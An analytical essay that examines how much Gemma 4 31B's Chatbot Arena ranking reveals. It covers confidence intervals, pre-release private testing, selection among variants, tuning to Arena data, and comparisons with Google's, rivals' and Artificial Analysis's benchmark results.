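*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang, Du and colleagues, 2025) found, in simulations on about 1.7 million past votes, that a few hundred dishonest new votes could raise a chosen model's rank. Some of these votes could be in battles without that model, because Arena fits every score together. Nothing suggests that anyone did this for Gemma 4, but the simulations show that a small disturbance can change a rank even on a board with millions of votes, and honest votes also vary by chance.

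In the release figures, Gemma 4 31B led Qwen3.5-397B by one point on Google's chart and by three in dodistyo's table. The larger lead raises Gemma's expected wins only from 50.1 to 50.4 in 100.

### The places the data allowed

Arena calculates a range of possible ranks for each model from the models' score intervals, and the same rule can be applied to open models alone. The 31B's interval is 1442 to 1460. No other open model's interval lies wholly above 1460, so the 31B could rank as high as first. Five other open models have intervals that reach above 1442 (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 Thinking, Qwen3.5-397B, the 26B and the fifth-place model), so it could rank as low as sixth. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, at 1425, would need a margin of more than ±17 to join those five.

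The lower limit could be slightly too generous if Google's chart also left out a model just below the 26B. That seems unlikely, because dodistyo put Qwen3.5-122B at about eighth, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scores higher, would fill seventh place. The range is still first to sixth with the June margins throughout (±8 for the two Gemmas and ±4 or ±5 for their rivals).

Third was the 31B's most likely true place in that range, assuming that each model's true score follows a bell curve around its published score and that GLM-4.7 was fifth with 1446 points and a margin of error similar to its rivals'. Under those assumptions, the 31B had about a 31% chance of being third, a 26% chance of being fourth, a 25% chance of being first or second, and an 18% chance of being fifth or sixth.

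## Checking the conditions under which it was ranked

Arena's margins of error account only for chance variation in the votes. They wouldn't show whether Google had tested several versions and kept the one with the highest score, or whether the ranked model differed from the one people can download. A launch-day rank is a fair guide to the released model only if four conditions hold. For Gemma 4 31B, one clearly did not, because its launch score came from votes cast before the release. There is no evidence that the other three failed, but Google and Arena have published too little to confirm that they held.

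| Condition for a fair rank | What is known about Gemma 4 31B | What is possible but not shown |
|---|---|---|
| The ranked model is the released one | Arena listed it under its official name, and Google's chart labels it "thinking" | It ran with special instructions, or differed slightly from the download |
| The votes are fresh, meaning that people cast them after the release | The launch score came from earlier votes | Later votes have since replaced the early ones |
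| Nobody picked it from several variants for its score | Arena lets developers test several variants, and Google gave no number | Google tested several and released the highest scorer |
| The developer didn't tune it to Arena | Google trained Gemma 2 on prompts from a dataset linked to Arena | Google did something similar for Gemma 4 |

### Votes from before the release

Google's chart shows scores as of 1 April 2026. Google released the weights on 2 April, and Arena added the 31B and the 26B to its text leaderboard the same day. The 31B's launch score was based on roughly 4,700 votes, and visitors must have cast nearly all of them before the release.

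LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Arena, first published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. A developer can put such a model on the site under an anonymous label, and visitors vote on it as they would on any other. Arena keeps the model there until its rating settles or the developer withdraws it, then sends the developer the result privately. This would explain how Google could plot scores for two models that weren't yet on the public board. Under the version of Arena's policy dated 30 April 2026, each anonymous model has its own label, so the two Gemmas probably appeared under at least two codenames.

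One of these may have been "significant-otter". AI Productivity's undated article *Google's Gemma 4 Spotted Testing on Arena* reported that responses from a model with this codename had identified it as "Gemma 4, a large language model developed by Google DeepMind". AI Directory (2026) also reported a sighting, crediting Ars Technica, but did not give the codename.

A model's claim about its own identity is weak evidence, because models can learn false identities from their training data. Google filters "mistaken self-identification data" out of Gemma's training for this reason. The name "Gemma 4" is somewhat more convincing than an older name would be, since another company's model would have had little chance to learn it before the release. But AI Productivity gave no source for the sighting and predicted a 120-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which Google didn't release in April. Even if the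 otter was a Gemma 4 model, it could have been the 31B, the 26B or a version that Google never published. The dates are much better evidence of pre-release testing than the codename.

A developer can see the result of votes cast before a release and then decide what to release. Votes cast after that decision are a check on the earlier result. The earlier votes aren't worse in themselves, because visitors don't know which models they are comparing in either case.

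The 31B seems to have gained few of them. It had 5,894 votes on the copy of the board from the second half of 2026, not many more than the estimated 4,700 at launch. If Arena kept the early votes, they probably still made up most of the total. Arena does sometimes drop early votes, as in July 2026, when it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four boards using only votes from 1 July onwards and recorded this in its changelog. The changelog has no such entry for Gemma 4, so the early votes probably stayed in. The 31B's nearly unchanged score in June is therefore a weaker check on the launch score than it looks, because both were probably based largely on the same votes.

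### A ranked model that differed from the released one

The version of a model that Arena ranks can differ from the one people can download, as happened with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Meta had entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" instead of the downloadable version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles for people to read and said it would add the downloadable version to the site. It also promised to update its policies, because Meta's reading of them "did not match what we expect from model providers".

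Nothing similar has come to light about Gemma 4. The ranked model has the same name as the released one, without a suffix like "Experimental". Arena, then called LMArena, wrote in its help pages that when a developer releases a model it tested under a codename, "that particular model's score" goes on the public board. Anyone can also download the 31B and compare its answers with those on Arena, so ranking a substantially different model would be risky.

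Arena's strictest rule may not have applied, though. Its April 2026 policy requires a developer to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, but only for models that Arena lists before they are publicly available elsewhere. The policy doesn't require this for a model that moves from anonymous testing to an ordinary release. In that case, Arena would have had to rely on Google's word or make its own comparison.

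The settings matter as well as the weights. Arena ranked the 31B in thinking mode, which is off by default. The April policy also let developers of public models choose a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer says this. Google hasn't published a system prompt for the ranked model, if there was one. Someone who runs a quantised 31B at home with thinking off is therefore using a model of the same name under different conditions from those in which it ranked third.

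### Picking the best of several variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how private testing affects Arena's rankings, using records of about 2 million battles that covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the records were public, but Arena removes private models from the data it releases. To find those models, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. These answers are the same weak kind of evidence as in the otter's case, although the researchers attributed a model to a developer only if it gave a consistent answer to several prompts.

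Many of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that enters its models on Arena. They began the study after one of Cohere's open models seemed to appear in fewer battles than commercial models.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private models from Meta on the main board, all shortly before the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google, most of them versions of Gemini. It found only one private test of Gemma 3, even though the three months it covered included the run-up to that model's release. If that count is right, Google didn't choose the released Gemma 3 from many privately tested versions.

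A developer that tests several variants and publishes only the best score will tend to publish one that is too high. Each score is the model's true strength plus an error from the limited number of votes. The highest of several scores is likely to have had a lucky error, so on average it is higher than a single test would give:

E[max(s₁, s₂, …, s_N)] > E[s_k]

Here s₁ to s_N are the measured scores of N variants with the same average strength, s_k is the score of any one of them, and E means the average over many repetitions. The inequality holds even if the variants are identical.

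Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about the size of the effect. In a simulation, the researchers drew variants' scores at random around 1200 and recorded the highest. Their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these numbers depend on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena is right that the simulation can't show the size of the effect on the real leaderboard. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

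The researchers also tried it on the site by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference was ordinary chance. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from such chance differences.

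Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 34 points, so Arena's voters probably preferred one version. Arena considers it useful to learn this, because "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". That argument is reasonable if the developer then releases the preferred version, but the developer is then using Arena's votes both to choose the model and to advertise it.

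Arena also rejected the charge that it favoured large companies. It wrote that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. Since the start of 2025, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, including vision models, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI. However, Arena promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, so the earlier policy had evidently left some of them unsure.

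### What selection could have added to the 31B's score

Gemma 4 31B's margin of ±9 at launch, which corresponds to a standard error of about 4.6 points (9 divided by 1.96), allows a rough estimate of how much it could have gained in this way. If Google had tested several equally good variants, each with as many votes as the 31B, and released the one with the highest score, the expected gain would be the standard error multiplied by the average maximum of a set of draws from a standard normal distribution, with one draw per variant.

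| Equally good variants tested | Average maximum of the draws | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 |

For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, the same method gives about 13 points, close to Arena's estimate of 11.

Even two variants could have changed the order, because the 31B led Qwen3.5-397B by only one point on Google's chart. With ten variants, the 31B's score without the lucky error would have been about 1444, behind Qwen3.5-397B and possibly the fifth-place model too. It would still have led DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by about 19 points and Mistral Large 3 by about 28, so an error of that size wouldn't affect Google's claim that the 31B outperforms some models 20 times its size.

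Google may have tested only one version of the 31B, in which case the gain was zero. The makers of GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking could also have tested several variants, since Arena's rules are the same for everyone. But by 2 April those two models had been on the text board for seven and nine weeks, long enough for new votes to dilute any such advantage, while Gemma 4's score had only just come out of private testing.

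### The "preliminary" tag and other changes

Arena's main response to the problem was a warning label. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it had promised to mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes came in, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The "preliminary" label that it introduced on 18 September 2025 covers more models. Arena applies it after release to the score of any model that it tested anonymously, and removes it once the model has "enough" fresh votes, a number that Arena doesn't define.

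By this rule, both Gemma 4 models should have carried the tag on 2 April, but it is unclear whether they did. The changelog entry for that day records only that Arena added them to the text board. Entries for new models generally list only the model and the board, so the lack of any mention of the tag proves little. A saved copy of the leaderboard from that day would settle it. Google's launch post gave the third and sixth places without any such warning. A year earlier, in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google had described that model's Arena numbers as "preliminary results received on March 8, 2025".

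Arena adopted some of the other recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. It has published a changelog of its methods since July 2025 and keeps a public list of retired models. The researchers had found that 205 of 243 models had practically stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. They considered this both a lack of openness and a threat to the scores. Because the mix of prompts changes over time, a retired model's old battles can distort the scores of the remaining models. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking.

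The two strongest proposals in "The Leaderboard Illusion" were that Arena should permanently publish the score of every private variant and limit how many a developer can test at once, for example to three. Neither is in Arena's April 2026 policy or the later version. Arena publishes scores only for models that the public can use, so leaderboard readers can't see how many versions of Gemma 4 Google tried or how the unreleased ones scored.

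### Tuning a model to Arena's voters

A developer can also raise a model's score by training it on the kinds of prompts that Arena's visitors write and the answers they prefer. Google has had unusually good access to this data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models from all developers together received 29.7%.

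Part of the difference came from how often Arena showed each model. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34% of battles, while the highest share for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Private testing widened the difference, because each extra variant collects more prompts. Hosting also contributed, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt Arena sends to it, whereas a developer whose model ran elsewhere could request only 20% of the data involving that model.

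In its reply, LMArena wrote that the researchers had put the share of open models at 8.8% by leaving out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, and that the correct figure was 40.9%. The paper gives 8.9% as the share of fully open-source models, whose developers publish more than the weights, and 29.7% as the share of open-weight models. Together these make 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure. LMArena didn't dispute that some developers' models appeared more often. It said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies often have several of them.

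Gemma counts as an open-weight model in these figures, but Google also receives the Arena prompts that go to Gemini. Companies that make only open models don't receive extra prompts through a proprietary model, so any benefit from Arena data could help Gemma in the ranking of open models. However, the figures end a year before the Gemma 4 release, and Google's share may have changed since.

To find out how much Arena data can help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with the same settings. Arena data made up 0%, 30% and 70% of their respective training examples. The researchers tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

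| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate on Arena-style prompts without improving general knowledge. One possible reason is that Arena prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January, so a developer who has one month's prompts can partly predict the next month's.

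Arena objected that the experiment used a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, so it can't show what would happen with live prompts and human voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But that figure is for models in general, and the correlation could be weaker for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts. The experiment makes it likely that such training helps on Arena, but it doesn't prove that the gain would be as large there, especially for a model like Gemma 4 that already has extensive conversational training.

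Google has used material of this kind before. According to its report *Gemma 2* (2024), the data for the later stage of training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, included the prompts from LMSYS-chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations from the group that started Arena. Google left out the answers in that collection, and a larger model wrote most of the answers that Gemma 2 learned from. Gemma 2 could therefore train on the sort of question that Arena's visitors ask, but it didn't learn from their votes through this dataset.

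For Gemma 3, Google trained reward models on human feedback. A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its scores guide the main model's training. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* doesn't identify the source of that feedback, which could have been paid raters, Arena votes or something else.

Google disclosed even less about Gemma 4. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes the later stage of training as similar to Gemma 3's, with thinking mode added, and says that Google chose the data carefully "to maximize model performance". It names no source of prompts or human feedback, and gives no codenames or number of variants tested on Arena. Google did filter benchmark questions out of the data for the first stage of training, but Arena has no fixed list of questions to remove. Style control wouldn't remove the effect of training on Arena prompts either.

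Training on prompts from real users is legitimate, and it may well make a model better for people who ask similar questions. If Google did this for Gemma 4, the 31B's score could be accurate for everyday chat, but the model could still be weaker at other work than one with the same score and no such training.

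## Reading Google's own benchmark results

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with checkable answers, so unlike Arena scores, they don't depend on voters' taste. Google published results for Gemma 4 on more than 20 of them. The 31B does very well on short problems in mathematics, programming and science, but much worse on long tasks and the hardest knowledge questions.

The table gives the main figures from the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* for the 31B, the 26B and Gemma 3 27B. All scores except the Codeforces rating are on a scale of 0 to 100.

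| Test | What it asks | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects, with up to ten options | 85.2 | 82.6 | 67.6 |
| MMMLU | General-knowledge questions in many languages | 88.4 | 86.3 | 70.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions with four options | 84.3 | 82.3 | 42.4 |
| AIME 2026 | Problems from an American school mathematics competition | 89.2 | 88.3 | 20.8 |
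| LiveCodeBench v6 | Short programs that solve coding-contest problems | 80.0 | 77.1 | 29.1 |
| Codeforces | Contest problems, rated on the scale of a competition website | 2150 | 1718 | 110 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Questions that experts wrote to be at the limit of academic knowledge | 19.5 | 8.7 | None given |
| HLE with search | The same, with a search tool | 26.5 | 17.2 | None given |
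| MMMU Pro | College-level questions about images and diagrams | 76.9 | 73.8 | 49.7 |
| MRCR v2 at 128k | Finding the right one of eight similar passages in about 128,000 tokens | 66.4 | 44.1 | 13.5 |
| Terminal Bench Hard | Tasks of many steps on a computer's command line | 36.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| τ²-bench, airline | Helping a simulated airline customer within company rules | 75.0 | 76.0 | 39.0 |
| τ²-bench, retail | The same for a shop | 86.4 | 85.5 | 6.6 |
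| τ²-bench, telecom | The same for a phone company, where the customer must also carry out steps | 69.3 | 43.0 | 3.1 |

### Short problems and long tasks

On AIME, the 31B solved about 27 of 30 problems. Every AIME figure in Google's table is a multiple of 1/120, as it would be if each model attempted the 30 problems four times. In that case, the 31B's lead over the 26B is a single answer out of 120. The competition took place a year after the January 2025 cutoff for Gemma 4's first stage of training, so the model can't have seen the problems during that stage. Google gives no cutoff for the later stage.

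The GPQA score of 84.3 corresponds to 167 right answers out of 198, where guessing would get about 50. The Codeforces rating of 2150 would put a human contestant in the site's Master class. Codeforces ratings use the same 400-point formula as Arena, so the 31B's 432-point lead implies that it should beat the 26B about 92 times in 100, compared with 52 in 100 from the two models' Arena scores.

Terminal Bench Hard, at 36.0, is the weakest result apart from HLE. Long tasks are harder partly because errors accumulate. A model that gets 98% of steps right and can't recover from a mistake would finish a 50-step task only about 36% of the time (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). Real agents recover from some mistakes, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a model can answer most single questions well and still fail most long tasks.

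HLE shows a different sort of weakness, since its questions are short but need rare knowledge. A small model has less room to store facts, which may partly explain the score of 19.5. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-27B is slightly smaller and its makers report 24.3.

The 31B can usually find a fact in a long document, but it is less reliable when several passages look alike. On RULER, a set of mostly simpler search tasks, it scores 96.4 at 128,000 tokens even without thinking. It scores 66.4 on MRCR, where it has to tell eight similar passages apart.

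The two Gemma models differ much more on these harder tests than on Arena. The 31B scores more than twice as high as the 26B on both HLE and Terminal Bench Hard, and leads it by 26 points on τ²-bench telecom. Someone who chose the faster 26B because it was only 11 points behind on Arena could be disappointed with it as an agent.

### The jump from Gemma 3

Going from 20.8 to 89.2 on AIME in one generation looks like an enormous improvement in the model. But Google tested Gemma 4 in thinking mode, which Gemma 3 lacks, so the gap combines a better model with a new way of using it:

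89.2 − 20.8 = (x − 20.8) + (89.2 − x)

Here x is the 31B's AIME score with thinking mode off. The first bracket is the improvement over the earlier model when both answer directly, and the second is what thinking adds. Google hasn't published x, so readers can't tell from its tables how much of the 68-point gap comes from each. Raschka makes the same objection and adds that the comparison also can't separate the effects of architecture, data and training.

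Some of the improvement doesn't depend on thinking. Google ran its long-document tests with thinking off for both generations, which makes them a fair comparison. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, the score rose from 66.0 for Gemma 3 27B to 96.4 for Gemma 4 31B. On LOFT, which tests finding the relevant texts in a large collection, it rose from 8.6 to 79.5. These large gains don't show how much better the 31B is at mathematics without thinking.

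E2B, the smallest Gemma 4 model, stores less than a fifth as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B. With thinking, it still scores higher on AIME (37.5 against 20.8) and LiveCodeBench (44.0 against 29.1), but it scores lower on MMLU Pro (60.0 against 67.6), which depends more on knowledge. Thinking probably accounts for a large part of this pattern, since writing out steps helps more with calculation than with recalling facts. Better training data for mathematics and code could produce a similar pattern, though, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

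The sample code in Google DeepMind's model card switches thinking off, so a developer who copies it will get whatever the model scores without thinking, rather than 89.2.

Thinking also takes time, and Google doesn't report how many tokens the 31B used in its tests. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's model used an average of 25,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025 and 14,000 per question on GPQA. On launch day, a user in jeffmcjunkin's Hacker News thread *Google releases Gemma 4 open models* got about 5 tokens per second from a quantised 31B on a high-end consumer graphics card. At that speed, 25,000 tokens would take about 83 minutes.

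The 87-point Arena gap between the two generations has the same problem, since Google's Arena score for the 31B also comes from thinking mode. The 31B's third place is less affected, because Kimi K2.5 was also ranked in its thinking version and the Qwen3.5 models run in thinking mode by default.

### Where Google's pages disagree

Google's product page has a row labelled "MMMLU" in which the 31B scores 85.2. The technical report and the model card both give 85.2 as its MMLU Pro score and 88.4 as its MMMLU score. The other scores in the row are also MMLU Pro scores, so only the label is wrong. Qwen3.5-27B scores 85.9 on MMMLU, so a reader of the product page would think Gemma was 0.7 points behind when it is 2.5 points ahead.

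For τ²-bench, the product page shows only the retail score, 86.4, which is the 31B's best across the three domains. The model card gives its average for all three, 76.9. Showing only the retail score makes the 26B look better by an even wider margin. Its retail score is within a point of the 31B's, but its average is only 68.2 because it scored 43.0 in telecom.

The pages also differ on the retail scores of the two smallest models. The product page lists 57.5 for E4B and 29.4 for E2B, while the technical report lists 67.1 and 34.6. The model card's averages for them, 42.2 and 24.5, don't match either set of scores. Google may have rerun the tests and updated only some of the pages. None of this affects the 31B, whose three domain scores do average 76.9.

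The main table in the technical report also has an error. Its caption says all models are in thinking mode unless marked otherwise, and Gemma 3 27B isn't marked. But the model card labels the Gemma 3 27B column "no think", and the report's own table of vision results lists Gemma 3 as non-thinking.

The technical report is the best source for the 31B's scores because it is the most complete and lists each τ²-bench domain separately. The model card gives the correct conditions for the Gemma 3 comparison, but the report's caption is wrong about them. The product page is best used only for the Arena figures.

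### The figures rival makers published

Google's benchmark tables compare Gemma only with other Gemma models. To compare the 31B with the models ranked near it on Arena, a reader has to collect the figures their makers published. *GLM-5* (2026) gives Z.ai's figures, *Kimi K2.5* gives Moonshot's, and Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* gives those for the largest Qwen model. The fourth rival, Qwen3.5-27B, is a dense model like the 31B, and its figures are in the model card by Qwen, Alibaba's model team.

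| Test | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-397B | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 | Safe to compare? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 85.2 | 86.1 | 87.8 | 87.1 | – | Roughly |
| MMMLU | 88.4 | 85.9 | 88.5 | – | – | Roughly |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.3 | 85.5 | 88.4 | 87.6 | 86.0 | Roughly |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.0 | 80.7 | 83.6 | 85.0 | – | Roughly |
| MMMU Pro | 76.9 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 78.5 | – | Roughly |
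| AIME 2026 | 89.2 | – | 91.3 | – | 92.7 | Not with GLM-5, which took only the first of two papers |
| HLE, no tools | 19.5 | 24.3 | 28.7 | 30.1 | 30.5 | Roughly, but GLM-5 took only the text questions |
| HLE, with tools | 26.5 | 48.5 | 48.3 | 50.2 | 50.4 | No, tools and settings differ |
| τ²-bench average | 76.9 | 79.0 | 86.7 | – | 89.7 | No, some makers changed the test |
| Codeforces | 2150 | 1899 | – | – | – | No, the problems differ |
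| Terminal-Bench | 36.0 (Hard) | 41.6 (2.0) | 52.5 (2.0) | 50.8 (2.0) | 56.2 (2.0) | No, the task sets differ |

A dash means that the maker published no figure for that test. Moonshot, for example, reported AIME 2025 instead of 2026.

**HLE with tools.** The 31B gains 7 points from its search tool, while the four rivals gain 20 to 24 from their tools. It might be bad at searching, or Google might have given it a simpler set-up. Google's label mentions only search, whereas the rivals' labels refer to tools in general. Z.ai allowed GLM-5 about 200,000 tokens of context for this test, and Alibaba's search agents delete old search results when the context gets too long. Google gives no such details, so the 22-point gap to Qwen3.5-27B can't be attributed to the model alone.

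Alibaba corrected faults in τ²-bench's airline tasks, using fixes that Anthropic had proposed. Z.ai applied the same fixes and also rewrote the instructions for the simulated customer in the other two domains, because the customer sometimes ended the conversation too early. Both changes are reasonable, but they can raise scores, and Google doesn't mention making either.

Qwen notes that it used its own set of problems for its Codeforces rating. Google doesn't explain how it measured its rating. When someone asked about this in the Hacker News thread, a member of the Gemma team replied, "On this one I dont know". Another reader confused the Codeforces ratings with the scores on Google's Arena chart, since both are labeled "Elo".

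The four rivals all used Terminal-Bench 2.0, while Google used a selection called Terminal Bench Hard. Even results on version 2.0 depend on the program that connects the model to the command line. In Z.ai's tests, switching programs raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 39.3 to 46.4 but lowered GLM-4.7's from 41.0 to 32.8. Z.ai also removed ambiguities from the task instructions, which raised GLM-5's score from 56.2 to 60.7.

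Two tests missing from the table have similar problems. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions, Google reports 98.9 for the 31B and Alibaba reports 92.6 for Qwen3.5-397B. But Google also reports 94.6 for the tiny E2B, which suggests that its scoring is more lenient. On OmniDocBench, a document-reading test, Google reports an error measure, where lower is better, while its rivals report a score where higher is better.

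### How much the settings matter

Even the rows marked "roughly" combine results from different laboratories. The makers of the rival models also tested some of the same closed models, so their tables show how much results can differ for nominally the same model. For each test, the next table lists the closed model with the largest gap between two makers' figures.

| Test | Model | One maker's figure | Another's figure | Difference |
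|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | GPT-5.2 | 86.7 (Moonshot) | 87.4 (Alibaba) | 0.7 |
| HLE, no tools | GPT-5.2 | 34.5 (Moonshot) | 35.5 (Alibaba) | 1.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 87.4 (Moonshot) | 90.7 (Alibaba) | 3.3 |
| MMMU Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 (Moonshot) | 70.6 (Alibaba) | 3.4 |
| τ²-bench | Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7 (Z.ai) | 85.4 (Alibaba) | 5.3 |

By this standard, the 31B and Qwen3.5-27B are practically level on LiveCodeBench, MMMU Pro and τ²-bench, with gaps of 0.7, 1.9 and 2.1 points. Qwen's 4.8-point lead on HLE is harder to dismiss.

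Scores can also depend on the number of runs and the token limit. According to FriendliAI's copy of the Kimi K2.5 model card, the AIME results are averages over 32 runs and the GPQA results over 8, with up to 96,000 tokens per answer. Z.ai allowed up to 131,072 tokens. Google states neither its number of runs nor its token limit, but all its GPQA scores correspond to whole numbers of right answers out of 198, as a single run would give. GLM-5 leads the 31B on that test by only about three questions, which another run could easily change, while Qwen3.5-397B leads it by about eight.

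### Level on Arena, behind on benchmarks

Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B can be compared on 13 results, counting HLE with and without tools separately. Qwen is ahead on nine and Gemma on four. Six of Qwen's nine leads are 1.2 points or less, so the two models look about equally good, with Qwen better on HLE and Gemma better on multilingual questions. These benchmarks don't explain why the 31B led Qwen by 47 points on Arena, which means winning about 57 of 100 head-to-head comparisons.

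The large models are more clearly ahead. Qwen3.5-397B beats the 31B on every test they share except IFEval. It leads by 0.1 points on MMMLU, 2.6 on MMLU Pro and 9.2 on HLE. Kimi K2.5 leads by 1.9 points on MMLU Pro, 5.0 on LiveCodeBench and 10.6 on HLE. On Arena, the 31B scored within four points of both.

One commenter in the Hacker News thread called it "very misleading" to feature the Arena score, since the 31B didn't match Qwen3.5-27B on most benchmarks. Another replied that public benchmarks are easier to fake than Arena. The 31B does trail on most benchmarks, though most of the gaps are too small to matter. Developers can also train on public benchmark questions, but nothing in the published figures shows that Alibaba did so, and Google could have done the same.

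Both sets of results can be accurate, because most Arena prompts are everyday questions that any of these models can answer. When both answers are correct, voters choose between them on clarity, tone or completeness, which the benchmarks barely measure. The 31B trails the large models most on HLE, where the questions are often too hard for it to answer correctly.

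## Comparing the rank with independent tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from different makers, placed Gemma 4 31B well below its Arena rank. At least eight open models released before Gemma 4 scored higher, including the slightly smaller Qwen3.5-27B.

### What the Intelligence Index combines

Artificial Analysis summarizes its test results in one number, the Intelligence Index. In April 2026 the index was at version 4.0, which combines ten tests. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* explains that four categories have equal weight: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, all models get identical prompts in English, and their only tools are a command line and the web.

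The table shows the results Artificial Analysis published on 6 April in *Gemma 4* (2026). The telecom and long-document scores come from Dataconomy's *Gemma 4 31B (Reasoning)* (2026), which lists Artificial Analysis's data as of 10 April. A dash means neither source gives the score.

| Test | What it asks | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Producing documents, spreadsheets and diagrams for work | – | – |
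| τ²-Bench Telecom | Helping a simulated phone customer | 60 | – |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Tasks of many steps on a command line | 36 | 33 |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific problems | 43 | 40 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 86 | 86 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Questions at the limit of academic knowledge | 23 | 22 |
| CritPt | Unpublished physics problems at PhD level | – | – |
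| IFBench | Following exact instructions | 76 | 76 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 62 | – |
| AA-Omniscience | Recalling facts without guessing, from −100 to 100 | −45 | −42 |
| **Intelligence Index** | All ten combined | 39 | 42 |

These results mostly match Google's own. The 31B's GPQA and Terminal-Bench scores are within two points of those Google published, though its telecom score is nine points lower. The comparison with Qwen3.5-27B changes more. On HLE, Qwen led by almost five points in the makers' own figures, but Gemma is a point ahead when both are tested under the same conditions, so Qwen's lead probably came from differences in testing. On MMMU Pro, which includes images, the makers' figures put Gemma two points ahead, but Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) puts it two points behind, at 73 against 75.

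Artificial Analysis attributes the 31B's three-point deficit on the index mainly to weaker agentic performance. But it counts Terminal-Bench Hard, where Gemma leads, as non-agentic, even though the test consists of long tasks with a tool. The weakness is therefore narrower than "agentic" suggests and must lie mostly in the customer-service and office-work tests.

The coding scores make it possible to estimate the size of that weakness. Dataconomy gives 38.7 as the 31B's overall coding score, which is the average of its two coding tests if Terminal-Bench Hard counts double. With the same weighting, the 31B leads Qwen by about 3.8 points in coding. Coding is a quarter of the index, so this lead adds about one point to the 31B's index score relative to Qwen's. The 31B still finished three points behind, so it must have lost about four index points in the other categories. If it lost them all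 in the agents category, which is also a quarter of the index, it scored about 16 points lower than Qwen there.

Bias in the judging is unlikely to explain this. GDPval-AA uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro to judge which of two models did the better job, so a bias toward Google's style would have helped Gemma.

### Thinking time and token use

Gemma 4 31B generated 39 million tokens during the tests, and Qwen3.5-27B generated 98 million. Of the other models at 42 points, MiniMax-M2.5 generated 56 million, DeepSeek V3.2 generated 61 million and GLM-4.7 generated 167 million.

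Artificial Analysis also tested both small models with thinking off. Qwen scored 37 using 25 million tokens, and Gemma scored 32 using 7.1 million. Across the four results, scores rise with the number of tokens used, from 32 to 37, 39 and 42. Part of Qwen's lead may therefore come from thinking for longer. A user who can't wait for Qwen's longer answers might do just as well with Gemma.

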